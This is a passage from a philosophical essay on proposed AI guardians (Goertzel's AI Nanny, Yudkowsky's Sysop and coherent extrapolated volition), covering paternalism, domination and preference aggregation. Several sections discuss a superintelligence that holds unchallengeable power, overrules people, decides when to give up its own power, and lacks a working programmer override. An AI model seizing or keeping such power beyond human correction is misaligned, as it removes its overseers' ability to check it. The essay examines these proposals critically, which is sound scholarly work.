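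This is probably the most useful argument here for a supporter of the Nanny, since it is hard to imagine a decision that fits the description better than one that risks extinction. But Dworkin sees that insurance of this kind is close to a blank cheque, so he adds two limits. The authorities must show exactly what harm they would prevent and how likely it is, and they must use any alternative that does not restrict liberty, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. A Nanny could easily fail both tests. Its reasons might involve inventions that nobody had made yet, and a worldwide force of robots does not seem to be the least restrictive method.

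Actual consent, such as Odysseus's order to his crew, also differs from the consent people would give if they were rational. Dworkin admits that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values. The same difficulty applies to some later proposals, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more.

### Three people and one program

Suppose an AI program can run on a home computer, and each time someone starts it there is a 5 per cent chance it will kill everyone. Olga is about to start it because she thinks it is an ordinary translation program. Marcus knows the danger. He has a disease that will kill him within a year, and he knows that if the program does not kill everyone, it has a 50 per cent chance of finding a cure. Grace lives in another country and has never heard of either of them.

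A milder version of the program could kill only the person who started it. Soft paternalism would let the Nanny stop Olga and explain the danger. She would almost certainly be grateful, since she only wanted to translate a letter. If she understood the explanation and still wanted to go ahead, the Nanny would have to let her.

Soft paternalism does not justify stopping Marcus. He understands the facts, and his risk is very reasonable by Feinberg's five tests. Starting the program gives him a 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 per cent chance of surviving his disease, and he has no chance without it. Hard paternalism would not justify stopping him either, because it allows interference for a person's own good, and starting the program is good for Marcus. A Nanny that stopped him to save his life would have misjudged his interests.

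If a shop sold Marcus the milder program, banning the sale would be impure paternalism, like banning the manufacture of cigarettes. Dworkin thinks such a ban may need stronger reasons than restricting the customer directly, because the shopkeeper would lose some freedom without being the person protected. He adds that the customer has to cooperate in the harm and could avoid it by choosing differently.

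Grace has no such choice when the program can kill everyone, because Marcus exposes her to a 5 per cent chance of death whatever she decides. The harm principle therefore allows the Nanny to stop him, and the case for doing so is overwhelming. On average, starting the program would kill 400 million of the world's 8 billion people, for a less than 50 per cent chance of saving one man. The harm principle would also allow the Nanny to stop Olga, even if she insisted, and to stop the shop from selling the program.

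The table shows which reasons could justify protecting each person.

| Reason | Olga, from herself | Marcus, from himself | Grace, from Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm to others | No | No | Yes |
| Soft paternalism | Yes, until she understands | No, once he has shown that he understands | Not needed |
| Hard paternalism | Yes | No, because the risk is good for him | Not needed |
| What rational people would agree to in advance | Yes | Probably not | Not needed |

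Marcus would be a better candidate for hard paternalism if he were healthy and wanted to start the program for fun. Hard paternalists could then say he was throwing his life away, while Feinberg would ask only whether he had really thought about it.

Goertzel writes that the Nanny would protect us "from ourselves and our technology". That description is wrong for people like Marcus, because the Nanny would be protecting Grace. If Marcus found a way to use the program without endangering anyone else, he would be like the smokers in the second boat, and a Nanny acting to protect Grace would have no reason to stop him.

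### Agreeing afterwards

Parents often restrict their children in the hope that the children will eventually approve. Dworkin calls this "future-oriented consent" and describes it as a kind of bet that the child will later see that the parent was right. A nanny relies on the same bet, and Goertzel's comparison of an AI guardian to a nanny suggests that humanity will be grateful once it has grown up.

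Later approval is weaker support for interference than it seems. Arneson explains that, on Feinberg's view, interfering with a free and informed choice is paternalistic even if the person later approves. Suppose some young people choose to smoke because they like how it looks, knowing that many older smokers regret it. Their older selves may wish somebody had stopped them, but Feinberg thinks the decision belongs to their younger selves.

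The Nanny could also shape the approval it depends on. Goertzel's list of the robots it would control includes teacher robots, and it would not be surprising if people thought well of a machine that had educated seven generations of children. Feinberg also warns that adults treated like children "will come in time to be like children". After 200 years of supervision, people might be less able to manage without a Nanny than they are now, and might approve of it mainly because they had never learned to live any other way.

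### The people who die waiting

Delay creates a further problem. If a good Singularity could cure ageing and disease, postponing it would mean that some people died who might otherwise have lived. One reader of Goertzel's essay complained that grand plans for AI could take a hundred years, by which time "we'll be long dead". (The reader liked the Nanny, but as a stopgap that would buy time.)

Goertzel considers a version of this objection in which people learn to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years but have to wait another 180 for the Nanny to step aside. He replies that they would not die in the meantime if the Nanny was working well, and that a little patience is a virtue.

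His reply depends on how soon the Nanny could end involuntary death. About 60 million people die each year, so if the Nanny took 20 years to end disease and ageing, about 1.2 billion people would die first. An earlier Singularity would not save all of them and might kill everyone else, but the delay would deny some of them their only chance of a much longer life.

Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of ending ageing, and that waiting a century would cut the risk to 1 per cent. Emma has 40 years left to live if the launch is delayed and the Nanny does not extend her life. Launching now gives her more years on average if success would give her more than about 44 (90 per cent of 44.4 is 40). Emma may still prefer to wait, because she cares about her grandchildren or would rather have 40 safe years. But if she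 wants to take the chance, a Nanny that stops her is probably not acting for her good.

In that case, making Emma wait is a sacrifice that the Nanny imposes on her for the benefit of other people, including many who are not born yet, rather than paternalism. Telling her that she will be grateful later would be false, because she will be dead by then. But the harm principle may well justify making her wait, because launching now would also expose billions of unwilling people to a 10 per cent chance of death.

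Polling people at the end of the delay on whether it was worthwhile would be misleading for the same reason. Nearly everyone who had lost by waiting would be missing, so nearly all the respondents would be people who had gained.

The calculation changes if the Nanny could cure ageing within 20 years. Emma would then live to see the cure, so waiting would be better for her too. The Nanny's work on disease would therefore matter a great deal to the case for delay, because fewer people would die waiting if the cure came sooner.

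Dworkin's view of suicide suggests a limit on delay. He doubts that rational people would agree to a complete ban, but he thinks they might agree to an enforced waiting period, since many suicidal people are in temporary despair. A delay can work the same way for people who outlive it, but a 200-year waiting period is a complete ban for someone with 40 years left.

A delay would therefore be easier to defend if it were shorter or ended as soon as a safe superintelligence was ready. Goertzel's third goal might allow an early handover, since it requires the Nanny to hand over power *within* 200 years, although he assumes in his reply about patience that it would wait the full term. An early handover would spare people a needless wait, but somebody would have to decide when the new AI was safe enough, and if that were the Nanny, it would be deciding when to give up its own power.

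## The Sysop and the objection from domination

Goertzel's Nanny was supposed to hand over power within 200 years. A decade earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a guardian with no fixed end date. In the "Sysop Scenario", part of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a superintelligent AI becomes the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. "Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer.

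An ordinary operating system lets each program use its own memory but stops it from overwriting another program's. The Sysop would do much the same for people and physical objects. Yudkowsky imagined it offering everyone an equal share of the Solar System and the chance to move their minds into computers, though anyone could stay on Earth if they preferred. People could do almost anything with their own share. But if someone tried to turn some of their matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would block the attempt and return an "illegal operation" error.

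The Sysop would also refuse requests to kill people or to upload them against their will, and it would step in if someone created a conscious being on a home computer to torment it. Yudkowsky's glossary defines the Sysop as "A living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself."

Most of these refusals follow Mill's harm principle, so the Sysop would be much less paternalistic than a nanny. People who wanted to risk only their own lives could do so.

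The property rules are harder to defend as only preventing harm. Yudkowsky worried that people might copy themselves until everyone was poor, and suggested that anyone who created a new person might have to give that person a minimum amount of computing power. A rule like this may be necessary, but it limits how many children people can have. Others might prefer to give larger shares to people who need more. A peace treaty has to settle who owns what before anyone can enforce it, so its author has to choose between these views.

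### One guardian or many communities

Yudkowsky was partly responding to Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. The polises are independent and at peace. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich was enough to make everyone peaceful.

He thought that if every new superintelligence founded its own community, one community would sooner or later attack the rest. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. Suppose there are 100 communities, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming an aggressor. The chance that all of them stay peaceful is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63 per cent. The table shows how this chance depends on the number of communities and the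 risk from each.

| Communities | 1% risk each | 0.1% risk each | 0.01% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

If 100 communities each have a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single Sysop that is equally reliable. But the other 99 communities could resist an aggressor, a safeguard that would be missing if the Sysop went wrong. If they could defeat 95 out of every 100 aggressors, the chance of disaster would fall to about 5 per cent. They would have to defeat about 99 out of 100 to match the Sysop's 1 per cent.

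The risks might not be independent either. If all 100 communities ran copies of the same AI, the chance that at least one went wrong could be close to 1 per cent, but if one did, the others probably would too.

Strong defences would protect communities from an aggressor, but Yudkowsky thought perfect defences would create an even worse problem. The rulers of a "hell polis" could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them. The harm principle would clearly allow a rescue, since the victims would not have consented, but nobody outside could break in.

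Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew whether attack or defence would win at the limits of technology, but together the two arguments gave him a reason to want a Sysop in either case.

In a middle case, though, a community's defences might be strong enough to hold off any single attacker but not the other 99 acting together. The communities could then defeat an aggressor or break into a hell polis without having a ruler. This would be a form of Deudney's negarchy. It would depend on 99 communities agreeing to act, and they might well not help the victims of a distant polis. They could also gang up on a community whose religion they disliked.

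### A prediction that Yudkowsky later dropped

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to build a friendly AI, not a Sysop directly. He predicted that the AI would decide to become a Sysop because of the problems with independent communities. If someone showed that those problems did not exist, or that a Sysop would not solve them, he would lose his reason for expecting one.

He listed three other claims that would favour independent civilisations if they were true. The first is that no single entity can be trusted with power, and the second is that it is unsafe for everyone to depend on one system. The third is that the frustration of people who hate Sysops outweighs the frustration of people in hell polises. The third claim would rarely be true if we simply counted people, because a polis with one trillion victims would have 125 for every person now alive.

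Yudkowsky called all of these claims factual, including the claim that imposing any one underlying rule on everyone is morally unacceptable, but no experiment could settle that claim. He expected a friendly AI to weigh moral arguments as well as evidence, so the AI that might become the Sysop would judge the case against having a Sysop.

By June 2002 he had stopped promoting the scenario. In *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* (2002), a post to a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, he wrote that "I should never have raised the damn subject" if it was going to prevent people from understanding friendly AI. He regretted the distraction more than the idea itself, since he still defended the Sysop in the same post.

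Two years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an AI guided by what humanity would want if people knew more. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian who would have ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. He was no longer sure of that position, because much of human nature would disappear if people could never affect each other without permission.

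In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) still hoped for a superintelligence that would set up better rules, fade into the background and finally vanish when people no longer needed it, but he did not think he had any right to program this hope into an AI. More recently, he has called for a global ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who heard him present the Sysop in about 2001, contrasts this call with his earlier views.

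### Pets of a kind owner

Robert Sparrow, who had accused the God Machine of dominating people even when it did nothing, made a similar charge against all superintelligent AI in 2023. He began with a remark from 1970 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow pointed out that a kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but the dog is still a pet. His argument, which draws on Pettit, goes roughly like this:

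1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A power dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they have no effective way to control or challenge it.
3. A superintelligent AI could interfere in anyone's choices.
4. People could argue with the AI, and it might even listen. But citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to overthrow it.
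5. A superintelligent AI would therefore dominate people, even if it were kind and always asked them what they wanted.

Sparrow concluded that making an AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that anyone who thinks research might produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing it.

The Sysop is a good test of this argument because it would do so well on Berlin's account of freedom. Yudkowsky thought he would have far more choices inside a friendly singleton than he had in 2002, when other people and the laws of physics constrained him. He may have been right, but in Pettit's terms a single doorkeeper would control all those choices, as well as every object that people might use to force a door open.

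### An AI that could not want to do harm

Yudkowsky first answered complaints about control by saying that nobody has much of it anyway. In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), he told a critic that people do not control their own quarks or neurons, and that every tool they use might fail. When Eugen Leitl, another mailing-list contributor, told him two years later that absolute enforcement was intrinsically evil, Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too.

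Comparing the Sysop to gravity misses the difference between a natural obstacle and one that an agent imposes. Gravity restricts everyone, but the Sysop would decide whom to restrict, and people would depend on its decisions.

A better version of the reply is that a well-designed AI would be unable to want to harm people, so there would be no will for them to depend on. Sparrow accepts that this could preserve freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also questions whether something with such constrained desires would count as an agent.

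The philosopher Morgan Luck answers the doubt about agency in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). Most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents. Luck adds that a perfectly good God could not want to do evil either, but people still think of God as an agent. This seems right, but it leaves open how to build the limit.

It also leaves open the question of who chose the limit. Suppose a landowner builds a wall across the only road out of a village and then dies. The wall has no will, but the villagers still have to live with the landowner's decision. In the same way, people under an AI with unchangeable goals would have to live with a decision its programmers made.

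Sparrow also objects that fixed goals might not match people's real interests. If the programmers got the definition of "harm" slightly wrong, an AI that could never change its goals would enforce their mistake for ever. If it could change its goals, people would depend on its judgement again.

### Many small masters or one large one

People dominate each other too, and a guardian could stop much of it. Ines works for a man who can sack her at will, rents a room from his brother and is afraid of her violent ex-husband. With a Sysop, she would own enough to live on, and her ex-husband could not hurt her. She would pass what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", because she could look any other person in the eye without fear or deference.

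Luck points out that Pettit himself once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a republic without domination, though Pettit may not have meant it literally.

Sparrow could reply that Ines has exchanged three weak masters for one with total power, the Sysop, and that she couldn't look it in the eye. Locke would have compared this to escaping polecats only to live with a lion.

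Still, the exchange might be a good one. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, and the victims in a hell polis would be about as dominated as anyone could be. Republicans who want to reduce domination overall can reject the Sysop for dominating people only by showing that other institutions would leave less domination in the world.

Laws against unfair dismissal and eviction, and police who answer to voters, could probably give Ines most of the same security without putting anyone above everybody else. The case for a Sysop is much stronger for victims in a sealed polis, whom no ordinary police force could reach.

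### Is survival worth the loss of status?

Luck's main reply to Sparrow is that some domination may be acceptable. If a friendly superintelligence would dominate people because they could never overthrow it, God would dominate them too. Luck argues that anyone who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises, and suggests rejecting the premise that people should want to be completely free.

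The comparison with God won't persuade everyone, because some people would prefer a universe without God for exactly this reason. Believers also usually regard goodness as part of God's nature, whereas programmers would have to find out whether their AI was good. People would also have to decide whether to build the AI, and no such choice arises with God.

Luck also describes two futures in which people use a friendly AI to become rich and decadent. They grow afraid of losing their luxuries and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and people wipe out or enslave all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, and concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while something exists that could stop them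 for the right reasons.

Few people would disagree about which future is better, but readers know that the humans in the story are about to commit an atrocity. People living through it would see only an AI overruling them, which would look much the same if the AI were mistaken. Luck is not very confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have this power.

Luck supports the argument with the example of parents, who have to be able to interfere in their children's choices to raise them. But parents lose most of this power when their children grow up, and a court can take a child away from a cruel parent. The Sysop would have no court above it, and it alone would decide whether the people it protected had outgrown it.

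Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, although he would see that as a threat rather than a promise. So even he treats domination as a very serious harm that survival might sometimes outweigh.

A rough calculation shows how much worse domination could make life before it would be better to refuse the guardian. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent without a guardian and 5 per cent with one. A free life is worth 1, a life under the guardian somewhat less, and extinction 0. Refusing the guardian then has an average value of 0.8, and accepting it has an average value of 0.95 times the value of a life under the guardian. Accepting is therefore better if domination makes life less than about 16 per cent worse. If the chance of extinction without the guardian were only 6 per cent, this limit would fall to about 1 per cent.

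The earlier calculations about Locke's lions and Bostrom's Panopticon included only the chance that a guardian would become a tyrant. Sparrow's argument adds a loss that is certain, because people would be dominated even if the guardian behaved perfectly. People who think of unfreedom only as bad treatment will consider this loss almost negligible, while Pettit's followers will consider it much larger. Predictions about the AI's behaviour can't settle their disagreement.

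### What an appeal would need

Pettit's theory requires that people be able to contest decisions effectively, but not that they run everything themselves. Suppose Priya, a historian, wants to simulate the Black Death in great detail. The Sysop refuses because it believes the million simulated villagers would be conscious and would suffer. Priya thinks they would be no more conscious than characters in a novel.

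To appeal, Priya would need to know and understand the Sysop's reasons. In his later proposal, from 2004, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI acting for humanity would do harm by arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Withholding the reasoning might protect people's independence of mind, but it would leave her without the reasons she needs to appeal.

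She would also need a judge other than the Sysop. A panel of people could hear both sides, but it might make a worse decision than the Sysop would. If it wrongly ruled for Priya, a million people would die of plague, whereas the opposite mistake would lose her a research project. The panel could therefore reasonably demand strong evidence from her, as long as someone could provide it.

The hardest part would be enforcing a ruling against the Sysop. Its designers could tell it to obey the panel, but it would then obey only because its own goals required it to. A court facing an army can at least hope that the soldiers will hold back, as many did in South Korea, but the Sysop would have no soldiers who might do the same.

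Yudkowsky considered a "programmer override" and decided against it. He explained in another *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* post that planning one would make people so anxious that the harm would outweigh the danger of not having one. His worry makes sense, because whoever held the override would dominate everyone else. An override controlled by a vote of all humanity would be much fairer, but a majority could use it to remove the protection of an unpopular minority.

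By 2004 Yudkowsky was considering a "Last Judge", someone who could look at what the AI was going to do and switch it off before the final launch. This would be a useful safeguard against a badly made AI. But it would only let one person decide once, and people born later would have no say, whereas Andrea can get her key back from Bob the next day.

Two separate AIs could check each other if neither could act without the other's agreement. Like Bostrom's structured transparency, this would make abuse less likely, but either AI could wrongly block a rescue. The arrangement would be safer, but it would not make anyone freer in Pettit's sense, because people would control neither AI.

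People would have real control over the guardian only if it needed something it could not control. For example, it might run on chips that need regular outside approval, as Buterin proposed. But a Sysop that controlled all the matter in the Solar System would control the chips too. A guardian that people can effectively challenge must therefore be weaker than the one Yudkowsky described, and might sometimes fail to stop an aggressor.

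### Leaving the Sysop

People who could not change the Sysop's decisions might at least be able to leave. In March 2001 a mailing-list contributor, Jim Fehlinger, asked whether someone could go off to a private universe without the Sysop, whether a friend could come along, and whether everyone could agree to leave together. Yudkowsky quoted these questions in his reply, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001), but did not answer them.

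He allowed people to leave only in an emergency. If some catastrophe made the Sysop Scenario unworkable, the AI would stop being a Sysop, and people could then leave in a "lifeboat" without it. He accepted that torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but said that the alternative would be extinction.

A general right to leave would bring back the problems that the Sysop is meant to solve. Even a hermit who left alone with a powerful computer could create victims inside it, or build a weapon and come back. To prevent this, the Sysop would have to go with the hermit, who then would not really have left. Yudkowsky likewise expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth among people who chose to stay there.

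On the day of departure, a hermit might be out of range and endanger nobody else, like the smokers in the second boat. But nobody could be sure that this would still be true a thousand years later.

If everyone chose to leave, no one would be left unprotected, but that would almost never happen. If each of 8 billion people had only a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to stay, about 8,000 would refuse to go. A majority could leave without them, but only if the Sysop stayed to protect those who remained. The Sysop would then have powerful neighbours it did not control, any of whom could become an aggressor.

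A right to leave *communities* is much easier to defend. If every resident of a polis could leave, its rulers would find it hard to torture anyone. But someone would have to make the rulers let residents go, including people the rulers had created and never told about the outside world. Whoever did this would need access to every polis, so the right to leave a community might depend on a guardian that nobody could leave.

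In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped for a superintelligence that would eventually vanish. Its disappearance would free everyone from its domination, but independent communities would be as likely as before to produce an aggressor. The AI could safely vanish only if people had by then found another way to stop aggressors. It would also have to judge correctly that they had done so, because it would no longer be there to deal with a mistake.

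## Coherent extrapolated volition and conflicting preferences

Under Goertzel's proposal, programmers would write the AI Nanny's goals, which would then apply to everyone else for up to 200 years. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would take its goals from humanity as a whole. It would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". Where those wishes agreed, the AI would act on them. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

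"Volition" is his word for what someone would want under these better conditions, which may differ from what they decide now. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Someone who knew this and gave Fred box A would be doing what he asked without helping him.

In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

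In the diamond example, the AI only corrects a factual mistake, but in the second example it sides with one part of Fred against another, relying on Fred's own wish to be better. If Fred were proud of his hatred, the AI would have much less basis for siding against it.

Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone because he didn't think the programmers deserved a larger vote than anybody else. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would want the other to build in its own doctrines, but both might accept a rule that the AI consult the whole world's considered wishes. This is a good argument between people who suspect they could be wrong, but it gives a fanatic without doubts little reason to cooperate.

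### How far an AI may guess

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The AI cannot predict what someone would want | There is a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | Someone's wishes contradict each other | You would complain if you got the banana and complain if you didn't |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now | At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible |
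| Coherence | Many people's volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition | Nearly everyone clearly wants the human race to survive |

Yudkowsky warns people not to guess for each other in this way. A helpful friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to, because humans are bad at such predictions and too fond of interfering with others "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protested. Berlin gave a similar warning in 1958 about rulers who oppress people in the name of those people's "real" selves.

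He exempts the AI from this rule, arguing that "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies." An AI might predict people better than a politician can, and it might have no urge to dominate them, but people can check only its short-distance guesses. At longer distances they would probably disagree with the AI even if it was right, so their disagreement could not show that it was wrong. A government that controlled such an AI could present almost any policy as what its citizens would want after fifty more years of reflection.

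### Sixty people against ten

People's improved wishes would still conflict, so the AI needs a way to choose between them. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear each preference is, rather than take a simple majority vote. He wrote that a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent.

He gave no formula, but suppose that out of 100 people, 60 mildly favour a plan, 10 strongly oppose it and 30 don't care. If a mild preference has a weight of 1, the plan wins when a strong preference has a weight below 6 and loses when the weight is above 6. With a weight of 7, for example, the plan loses by 70 to 60.

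There is a respectable argument for using weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry describes a proof by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that votes produce the greatest total benefit when each person's vote counts in proportion to what that person stands to gain or lose. But applying this rule requires measuring those gains and losses on one scale. Even scans of everyone's brain would not show how much of one person's distress should outweigh another person's pleasure, so the programmers would have to choose a conversion rate or teach the AI how to choose one.

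Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's preferences cannot avoid deep moral commitments and only moves them elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. For example, the choice between a weight of 5 and a weight of 7 decides whose preferences win, even though it looks like a technical setting.

A scale that gives each person's best outcome a 1 and their worst a 0 may seem neutral, but with only two options it removes the differences in strength of preference that it was supposed to measure. Everyone who prefers one option would have a gap of exactly 1 between the two, so the 60 would outweigh the 10 however strongly the 10 felt.

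Even a perfect measure of how much people care would not settle what they have a right to do. If the ten smokers on the ship cared more than nine times as much as the other 90 passengers, a weighted vote would let them light their stoves. In practice, the other passengers would probably care a great deal about not drowning, but their claim to protection under Mill's harm principle does not depend on how much they care.

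### Listening for "no"

Yudkowsky also proposed that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

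This rule suits a guardian against existential risks, because people who disagree about the good life can still agree that they don't want to be wiped out. It also limits how much the guardian would control their lives.

An AI that prevents enough outcomes is in effect steering the future. If there are ten possible futures and the AI rules out nine, it has chosen the tenth. Ruling out all ten would be just as serious a problem, and this would happen if a different tenth of humanity strongly opposed each future and that was enough to block it.

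Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules within two days of writing them. He decided that the first version of the AI should mainly find out what system people wanted to replace it with, which might not be an AI. If people agreed strongly enough, they could then rewrite everything, including the rules about agreement. He worried that a system based on compromise would be almost impossible to get rid of, because removing it would also require a compromise.

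This makes the programmers' choices less permanent, but if people disagree about the replacement, the first version still needs some way to weigh their conflicting wishes.

### A vote that goes round in circles

Amira, Ben and Chloe have to choose between a global surveillance system, a treaty banning the most dangerous research, and doing nothing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
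|---|---|---|---|
| **Amira** | Surveillance | Treaty | Nothing |
| **Ben** | Treaty | Nothing | Surveillance |
| **Chloe** | Nothing | Surveillance | Treaty |

Amira wants as much protection as possible. Ben wants protection too, but he would rather accept the risk than live under surveillance. Chloe doubts that there is much danger. If the others insist on doing something, she prefers surveillance to a treaty, because she thinks a treaty would stop useful research while cheats ignored it.

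Amira and Chloe prefer surveillance to the treaty. Amira and Ben prefer the treaty to doing nothing. Ben and Chloe prefer doing nothing to surveillance. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each person's ranking is consistent. The French philosopher Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

If the three vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result, because the option left out of the first vote will win the second. If the first vote is between surveillance and the treaty, surveillance wins and then loses to doing nothing. But if the first vote is between the treaty and doing nothing, the treaty wins and then loses to surveillance.

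The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) entry gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

1. Unrestricted domain: the procedure works whatever rankings people have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
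3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can meet all five conditions when there are at least two people and more than two options. Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except the second. A dictatorship meets every condition except the fifth. Hobbes's arbitrator is close to a dictatorship, since both sides must accept the arbitrator's decision whatever they think of it.

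The theorem does not prove, as people sometimes think, that there is no such thing as the will of the people, because people's actual rankings may still allow one option to beat each of the others by majority vote. Suppose Chloe learns that the treaty would be much milder than she thought, and now ranks it second and surveillance last. The treaty then beats doing nothing, with the votes of Amira and Ben, and beats surveillance, with the votes of Ben and Chloe.

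The circle disappears because all three now treat the treaty as a middle course between doing nothing and surveillance, and like each option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting by an odd number of people never goes in circles when their preferences have this shape. Some evidence suggests that discussion can move people's preferences towards this shape. Yudkowsky's idea of asking what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together is therefore more promising than a poll of what they think today. But Chloe might know everything about the treaty and still like it least.

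### Scores instead of rankings

The AI that Yudkowsky described would use more than rankings. Suppose it scores each person's favourite option 10, their least favourite 0, and the third in between according to how much they like it.

| | Surveillance | Treaty | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amira** | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Ben** | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Chloe** | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 13 | 19 | 16 |

The treaty wins, and there is no circle. Adding up scores escapes Arrow's theorem because the theorem covers only procedures that use rankings.

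Now suppose that Chloe cares twice as much as the others, so the AI doubles all her scores. Doing nothing then gets 26, surveillance gets 16 and the treaty still gets 19. The gaps between Chloe's options are in the same proportion as before, so the winner changes only because her feelings are now stronger relative to Amira's and Ben's.

The economist Amartya Sen found that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. The measurements must also be comparable between people. People make rough comparisons all the time, and most would agree that a man who loses his leg suffers more than a man who loses his umbrella. Arrow therefore seems too sceptical in thinking that it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But it is much harder to say whether Ben hates surveillance 1.3 times as much as Amira fears extinction, and a difference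 of that size could decide a close vote.

Another method is to take the middle score for each option. The treaty then wins with 9, against 6 for doing nothing and 3 for surveillance, and it still wins if the AI doubles Chloe's scores. Late in life, Arrow came to see that grading the options opened up possibilities his theorem had left out. But taking the middle score largely ignores extreme opinions, even when they reflect serious harm. In the 60-against-10 case, the person in the middle is one of the 60, so the strong objections of the 10 would not change the result. The method also requires people to mean roughly the same thing by each grade.

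### The book neither of them should have to read

Weighing everyone's preferences also creates a problem for private life. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, starts from the view that some decisions should be yours alone. If you want pink walls, it should not matter that most of your neighbours would prefer white. He shows that even a very small amount of this freedom can conflict with giving people what they unanimously prefer.

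Sen imagines two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lewd** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| **Prude** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy shocking Prude even more. Prude hates the book but would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. The conflict follows in four steps:

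1. Whether Lewd reads the book or leaves it alone should be up to Lewd, who wants to read it. "Lewd reads it" is therefore better than "nobody reads it".
2. Whether Prude reads the book or leaves it alone should be up to Prude, who doesn't want to. "Nobody reads it" is therefore better than "Prude reads it".
3. From these two steps, "Lewd reads it" should be better than "Prude reads it".
4. But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so a rule that respects unanimous preferences must rank those two the other way round.

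The general result, which philosophers call the liberal paradox, is that no procedure can simultaneously accept any rankings people may have, avoid circular results, respect unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. Sen's proof does not need Arrow's condition about irrelevant alternatives.

*The Possibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971), a reply in the same journal, argues that knowing the intensity of people's preferences would solve such paradoxes, but notes that this requires comparing how strong different people's preferences are. Few liberals might like the solution, however. If Lewd took enough delight in shocking Prude, total preference satisfaction would be highest if Prude read the book.

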